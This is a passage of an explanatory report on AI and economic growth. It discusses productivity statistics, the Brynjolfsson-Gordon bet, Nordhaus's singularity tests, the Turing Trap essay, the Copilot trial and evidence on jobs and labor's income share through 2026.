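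This depends heavily on $\phi$. Bloom, Jones and colleagues put it at −2.1, and with that value the same change in $\beta$ raises growth by only about 40%. Computer vision may also be a poor stand-in for the rest of science, because more compute reliably improves the scores of vision models but doesn't shorten a drug trial. The model also could not have produced explosive growth, since the team assumed that $\beta + \phi$ stays below 1. They find a lasting rise in growth of perhaps one percentage point, and only after deep learning has spread through all of research.

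### The J-curve and Gordon's objection

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained the weak statistics differently, with what they call the productivity J-curve. A technology with uses across the whole economy, such as electricity or computers, brings benefits only after firms have retrained their staff and reorganized work around it. Syverson (2026) compares a team that redesigns a company with a team that puts up an office building. Statisticians count the building as output but the redesign only as a cost, although it too will be useful for years.

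If an economy that could produce 100 diverts 3 of that to retraining and reorganization, its measured output is 97, though its true output is still 100. A few years later, the work is finished and the new methods raise output to 102. Measured output has grown by 5.2%, but true output has grown by only 2%. Even that 2% is a return on the earlier investment, but because statisticians never recorded the investment, they attribute the gain to higher productivity.

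Diverting resources lowers measured growth only while the share of output diverted is increasing. If the economy diverts 3% of its output every year, measured output stays 3% too low but grows at its normal rate. To take one percentage point off growth for a decade, the uncounted investment would have to rise from nothing to about a tenth of output. Syverson reports that errors of this size are possible, and in the trio's work on other technologies, the understatement could last well over a decade and add up to more than 10%. But investment in AI was still small in 2022, so AI's own J-curve could explain very little of a slowdown that had begun in the mid-2000s. Computers and software in general might explain more of it.

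The idea has some historical support. Electric power arrived in the early 1880s, but productivity growth did not pick up until the 1920s, after companies had learned to rebuild their factories around it. American productivity grew by 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, while businesses were buying computers, and by over 2.5% a year in the boom that followed.

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks the large gains from digital technology are already past. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) summarize his view as being that the boom that ended around 2004 was a one-time gain from installing computers across the economy. Gordon regards plumbing, electricity and mechanization as far more important than anything invented since. In *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?* (2018), he calculated that US GDP growth fell from 3.2% a year in 1970–2006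 to 1.4% in 2006–16, and that productivity accounts for only half of the fall. The rest comes from slower growth in hours worked, which better technology would not reverse.

Both explanations fit the slow growth after 2005. The J-curve's drawback is that slow growth is hardly evidence against it, because supporters can always say the payoff is still to come. Syverson warns that even persistently weak figures would not show that AI has no effect.

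### The bet

Brynjolfsson bet Gordon that productivity in the US private nonfarm business sector would grow by an average of more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon thought 1.8% was out of line with the historical record. The loser gives $400 to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, according to *The coming productivity growth* (2021), a blog post about Brynjolfsson's research.

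In 2021 Brynjolfsson and a co-author cited a 5.4% annualized rise in productivity in the first quarter as a sign of a coming boom, but productivity then fell back until mid-2022. Syverson attributes most of this rise and fall to measurement. When restaurants and hotels close, for instance, average output per hour goes up because the remaining workers are in more productive industries.

Since then Brynjolfsson has pulled ahead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) puts productivity growth at 2.1% a year from the end of 2019 to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. This period starts one quarter before the bet does, but it is close enough to show who is ahead. Productivity now has to grow by only about 1.2% a year until the end of 2029 to average 1.8% over the decade. Brynjolfsson would win even if growth fell back to 1.5%, so his winning would not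 prove there had been an AI boom.

Brynjolfsson had not claimed victory by early 2026, but he wrote in the *Financial Times* that the data for 2025 suggested the economy was moving into a "harvest phase". Andrew McAfee, his longtime co-author, quotes the article in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Rock told McAfee that any effect of AI in the statistics probably came from the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI was still too new to show up.

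Quarterly figures are too noisy to settle the matter. Productivity rose at an annualized rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026), but it was up 2.1% from a year earlier (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). The figures also get revised. Early in 2026 the Bureau raised its estimate of productivity growth for the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%, mostly because it lowered its estimate of hours worked, while its estimates of output for those quarters had not changed.

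It is also unclear how much of the improvement is due to AI. Syverson dates the faster growth, about 2.2% a year, from mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released, and notes that a surge in new businesses and job changes began around the same time. AI may have started to contribute later. Industries that adopted more AI had a larger rise in their contribution to productivity growth, but the pattern is weak enough that it could be due to chance. Leaving out retail makes it more than twice as strong, but Syverson admits that this exclusion is hard to justify.

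Workers also still used generative AI for only 5.7% of their hours in mid-2025, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. If they were 25% more productive during those hours, total output per hour would be about 1.4% higher. That is a little over half a percentage point for each year since ChatGPT's release, which would account for most of the acceleration. If they were 10% more productive, it would be about 0.2 points a year. Nobody has measured the true gain for the whole economy.

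In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget projections for Congress, included an AI-related rise in output per worker in its projections for the first time. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that if the gain never comes, counting on it will make trade barriers and immigration limits look less costly than they are.

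Growth of around 2% is even weaker evidence about whether growth will explode, because the models predict steady growth until workers stop being the bottleneck. Productivity data alone are therefore not enough to detect an explosion early.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus proposed six tests for an approaching singularity, which he defined as economic growth above 20% a year. His results for the United States come from a January 2017 draft. In the version he published in 2021, he kept the same six tests and still concluded that the singularity was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, has since turned three of the tests into a regularly updated tracker and added further indicators in *Tracking the economic singularity*.

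| Sign | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines substitute easily for workers (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous | Not tracked: hard to estimate |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster than output | No | Not tracked: could go either way |
| Computers and software make up more of the capital stock | Yes | Mild to strong evidence |
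| Statistics are missing rapid productivity growth | No | Not tracked: hard to measure |

The two signs that Nordhaus found pointed to a distant date. Capital's share of income had risen by about half a percentage point a year since 2000. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when that share reaches about 80%, which at the same pace would happen around 2100. The information-capital test gave a date more than a century away. Both projections assume a constant pace, but the pace increases in his model, so the dates may well be too late. In the simulation, growth exceeds the chart's range only after about 70 years, and an economy in the early decades of that path might fail several of the tests.

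Comparing capital with output may also have been the wrong test. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab argues that once growth no longer depends on workers, each machine would probably produce more and more, so capital would fall relative to output. If so, the negative result is not evidence against an approaching explosion in growth.

Of the lab's 12 indicators, six were neutral in July 2026, four gave mild evidence and two gave strong evidence. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". Growth in output per hour and in total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs) were both neutral. This is compatible with Syverson's acceleration, because 2.2% is still well below the nearly 3% of the 1995–2004 boom. The strong evidence came from capital's share of income and from the share of software and research in business capital. Both had been rising for years, and the lab compares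 recent values with a trend that it holds flat from 2010, so the continuation of an old trend can count as strong evidence.

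## Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap essay and the first studies of language models at work (2022)

Brynjolfsson's bet with Gordon was about how much digital technology would add to output. In *The Turing Trap*, an essay he posted in January 2022 and published in *Daedalus* that spring, he considered who would receive the gains. Brynjolfsson (2022) argued that technologists, managers and lawmakers were all pushing AI too far toward imitating people, and that this could leave a majority without economic or political power. The title refers to a test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its answers from a human's.

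### How imitation could become a trap

Brynjolfsson distinguishes automation, which uses AI to do what workers already do, from augmentation, which uses it to let them do new things. Both raise productivity, but AI that imitates people substitutes for them, and in the growth models a good enough substitute lowers labor's share of income.

Brynjolfsson was more concerned with bargaining power. A worker who knows something a firm cannot do without can demand higher pay and a say in decisions, and the firm cannot take that knowledge out of the worker's head. Once software contains the same knowledge, the firm can own it, copy it and sell it. Wealth then becomes concentrated in fewer hands, and so does political influence. A fully automated economy could still provide everyone with a generous income. The trap is that people who no longer contributed to production would depend on the owners' willingness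 to keep paying them, and would have no way to improve their position if the payments stopped.

Brynjolfsson cited free trade as a precedent. Economists had recommended opening markets and compensating the workers who lost out, but the winners grew more powerful and never paid the compensation. The step from lost wages to lost political power is still the weakest in the argument, because people without jobs can vote. Retired Americans produce little and rely heavily on public pensions, yet politicians rarely dare to cut them.

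Median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820, which Brynjolfsson took as a sign that augmentation has mattered more than automation for most of that time. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, and demand for flights grew so much that airlines hired more pilots. He warned that newer technologies might not follow this pattern.

### Why he expected too much automation

According to Brynjolfsson, researchers like to copy human abilities because they already know the task is possible and useful. Managers like automation because wages are usually their largest cost and putting a machine into an existing process is easier than redesigning the process.

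To show what they miss, he imagined that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece 3,500 years ago. Machines would herd the sheep, weave the tunics, repair the carts and chant over the sick. The Greeks would have had unlimited leisure, but their health and living standards would have been far below ours, because making existing goods such as clay pots free adds only limited value. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, and 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

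The example works because the list of tasks is fixed. Machines that could do anything a person can, including inventing, would have gone on to make more than clay pots. So the example is a good argument against automating today's tasks one by one, but a much weaker one against the kind of AI Davidson was asking about.

Lawmakers favor automation through the tax code. In 2021 the top federal tax rate in the United States was 37% on labor income and 20% on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson compared two firms that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. The second firm generates far less tax revenue because it pays no wages, which are subject to payroll and income taxes.

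Neither comparison is quite fair. The first firm creates more income, since it pays wages on top of earning the same profit. And the 20% rate applies to shareholders after the company has paid corporate tax, which was 21% in 2021. Of $100 in profit, the government could take $21 from the company and 20% of the remaining $79 from the shareholders, or about $37 in total. But investors can put off capital gains tax for decades, and their heirs may never pay it, while wages are also subject to payroll tax. Research by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo gave Brynjolfsson better support. They compared firms' effective tax rates and found them much higher on labor than on equipment.

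Brynjolfsson did not want to slow AI down. He proposed taxing income from labor and capital equally, or even taxing wages less, for example through a larger tax credit for low earners. He also wanted public support for training, because a company that trains its staff may lose them to a competitor. He wanted researchers to replace the Turing test with benchmarks that reward systems for doing more than people could alone.

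The tax proposal was gaining support shortly before ChatGPT appeared. In *How to Survive the A.I. Revolution*, Michael Spence, an emeritus economics professor at Stanford, told Reese (2022) that a tax system friendlier to employment would probably lead firms to focus more on people and perhaps on augmentation.

### Automation for one worker, augmentation for another

In an endnote, Brynjolfsson conceded that the distinction between complements and substitutes is clear in theory but "trickier in practice". This is partly why he preferred broad incentives to rules about particular technologies. But cheaper labor encourages firms to hire people whether or not their technology lets those people do anything new.

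In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argued that the distinction was the wrong focus. In their model, a job consists of two tasks that are useless without each other. Only specialists can do the first task well, but anyone can do the second. Firms therefore hire only specialists, and everyone else works elsewhere for lower pay.

Suppose there is one specialist for every two other workers. The specialist earns up to 1 a day, and each of the others earns 0.6. AI then takes over the first task. Splitting the job between a machine and a person wastes a fraction $\beta$ of the output, say 40%, and the AI costs a fraction $c$ of what is left, say 30%. But each person now spends the whole day on the second task and gets through twice as much of it, so a day's work is worth

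$$2(1-\beta)(1-c) = 2 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.84.$$

The specialist loses up to 0.16, the other two gain 0.24 each, and total pay rises from at most 2.2 to 2.52. If everyone had been a specialist, everyone's pay could have fallen.

London's taxi drivers fit the model. They used to study for three or four years to memorize the city's streets, until phones could give directions for free. Taxi drivers' wages fell, but anyone with a car could now compete with them. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and Agrawal and colleagues put the number of Uber drivers at more than ten times that (a count of people, not hours worked). They expected AI diagnosis to help America's 3 million nurses in a similar way and hurt its 760,000 doctors. Computers and the internet, by contrast, let people do new things but still widened inequality, because the best-educated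 workers gained most.

This is a strong objection to judging a technology by whether it copies a human skill, but a weaker reply to the rest of Brynjolfsson's argument. The model assumes that AI leaves the second task to people and that competition for workers passes the gains on to those workers. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the owners of AI might have enough market power to keep the gains, which is what Brynjolfsson feared.

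### Scoring occupations for exposure

Before ChatGPT, economists could only estimate which jobs AI might affect. The usual method is to split each occupation into tasks and rate how well AI could do or assist with each one. The result is called the occupation's exposure, and high exposure does not mean that the jobs will disappear.

In *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (2018), Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock took 964 occupations and 18,156 tasks from a US government database and grouped the tasks into 2,069 activities that different jobs share. Online raters judged each activity against 23 statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements covered only technical feasibility, not cost, law or whether anyone would want a machine to do the work.

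Most occupations scored surprisingly close to the average of 3.47. Economists got 3.46, massage therapists scored lowest at 2.78, and concierges were among the highest at 3.9. Scores for individual tasks varied almost three times as much. A job with one task at 4.5 and another at 2.5 has the same average as a job where both score 3.5, but only the first offers an obvious way to divide the work between a machine and a person. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that machine learning would lead firms to redesign jobs more than to eliminate them.

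In the Turing Trap essay, Brynjolfsson summarized the finding by saying that machine learning could do every task in zero of 950 occupations. The 2018 paper made the slightly weaker claim of "few if any". He gave the example of radiologists. AI might read mammograms better than they do, but the job has 26 other tasks, such as comforting a worried patient. The finding applied to the machine learning of 2018, and the team warned that others would have to update the ratings as the technology improved. Employment can also fall when a job is only partly automatable. If a machine does half of the work, a firm may need only half as many people unless demand grows.

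### Early work on language models

Economists had begun to consider language models by August 2021, when Stanford researchers published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. Foundation models are large models, such as GPT-3, that developers can adapt to many uses. Zanele Munyikwa, Mina Lee and Brynjolfsson wrote the short section on economics. They calculated that about 13% of US occupations have a primary task related to writing, and that people in those occupations earn a total of over $675 billion a year. That figure covers pay for all their work, so it indicates how many jobs might change rather than how much money AI could save.

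They also thought that models might speed up innovation and so raise the growth rate, and that the cost of training would concentrate ownership in a few large companies. They expected the models to assist people in creative work more than replace them, partly because the models were still poor at open-ended writing, a reason that would hold only until the models improved.

The first practical test was in programming. OpenAI had trained a version of GPT-3 on computer code and named it Codex. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems, while GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts at each problem, Codex solved 70.2%.

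In March 2022 OpenAI invited outside economists to study how Codex was affecting work. Manning, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Research Agenda for Assessing the Economic Impacts of Code Generation Models*, listed six subjects: productivity, employment, skills, competition between firms, consumer prices and inequality. They treated economic harm as a safety problem. Codex was too weak to cause large-scale disruption, but later models might not be, so they wanted research methods ready before OpenAI had to decide whether to release one. They proposed giving Codex to randomly chosen workers or firms and comparing them with the rest. They also suggested that Codex might reduce demand for entry-level programmers and increase it for senior engineers.

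### The Copilot trial

Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub ran a trial of this kind between 15 May and 20 June 2022. They tested GitHub Copilot, a tool based on Codex that suggests code while a programmer types. GitHub announced the result on 7 September in the blog post *Research* (GitHub, 2022), and *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) gave the details.

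They hired 95 programmers through the freelancing site Upwork, most of them in India or Pakistan, and randomly gave 45 of them access to Copilot. Everyone had to write a simple web server in JavaScript that passed twelve automatic tests. Pay ranged from $20 to $160, with more for faster work.

| | With Copilot | Without Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 45 | 50 |
| Finished the task | 35 (78%) | 35 (70%) |
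| Average time of those who finished | 71 minutes | 161 minutes |

The programmers with Copilot took 55.8% less time, with a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 89%. Peng and colleagues also call this a 55.8% increase in productivity, which understates the gain, because someone who finishes in 71 minutes instead of 161 can do 2.3 times as much in the same time.

The trial is good evidence that Copilot sped up this task, though the wide confidence interval leaves the size of the effect uncertain. It is poor evidence about programming in general, because a small, self-contained program with a clear test of success suits a code model unusually well, while most professional work involves changing large programs that other people wrote. Peng and colleagues did not measure the quality of the code. They reported that less experienced programmers gained more, but with only 70 people in the analysis,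 that difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review of later research, describes a test in which Copilot reduced effort by about 70% on simple tasks and about 20% on more complex ones.

Peng and colleagues suggested that similar gains across all computer and mathematical occupations would have a notable effect on GDP. Workers in those occupations earned $465 billion in 2021, about 2% of GDP. Cutting the cost of their work by 55.8% would produce a one-time saving of about 1.1% of GDP, but only if all of their work were as easy to speed up as writing the web server.

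### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later the economist Paul Krugman asked in *The New York Times* whether robots were now coming for skilled jobs, because so much office work consists of summarizing and writing. Agrawal and colleagues later drew a more hopeful lesson, that the ability threatening people who wrote for a living could also help workers held back by poor writing. Their example was a story that circulated that December about a British landscaper who wrote poorly and had used OpenAI's technology to turn a garbled note to a client into a polite and correct email.

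Neither reaction was based on economy-wide measurements. Eloundou and colleagues published the first broad estimates of exposure to language models in March 2023, in *GPTs are GPTs*. They estimated that about 80% of American workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected by language models, and that about 19% could have at least half of their tasks affected.

### Jobs and pay since 2025

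The best-known evidence of job losses concerns entry-level workers, a group OpenAI's agenda had singled out. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to people of the same age in less exposed ones. There was no such decline among older workers in the same occupations. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, which supports the distinction in the Turing Trap essay.

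Critics pointed out that the decline began before many firms were using language models, and just as interest rates rose and technology companies stopped hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found the same pattern when they left out technology firms. They also compared workers within the same firm, which rules out anything that affected all of a firm's staff equally, but not a downturn that hit junior office staff hardest.

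Other researchers found little or no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than 1%. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations had shown no discernible disruption since ChatGPT's release. Both results are compatible with the payroll study, because losses confined to the youngest workers in some occupations would barely change an average. But they are evidence against a large effect on the whole workforce by that date.

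Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried to measure automation and augmentation. Its researchers count a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little further involvement, and as augmentation if the user works through it with the model, learns from it or has it check their work. Augmentation led by 57% to 43% in Anthropic's first report, in February 2025. By September 2025 automation was slightly ahead, at 49% to 47%, and it made up 77% of use among businesses that built Claude into their own software. In the January 2026 report, augmentation led again in ordinary conversations, by 52% to 45%. These shares don't show what happens to users' jobs.

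AI has since become much better at doing whole jobs alone. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Unlike the Copilot trial, which measured how much faster a freelancer could work with AI, the index measures how often a client could do without the freelancer. It is also the kind of benchmark Brynjolfsson wanted researchers to give up, since an agent scores by matching a person. Most projects still fail, so someone has to check the results.

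Labor's share of income has continued to fall. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to official figures reported by the *International Business Times* that December. 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The measure excludes the earnings of the self-employed, so it is lower than the 60% or so in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios. Brynjolfsson wrote about a declining labor share in 2022, before language models were widely used, and the official figures do not show how much of the fall since then, if any, is due to AI.
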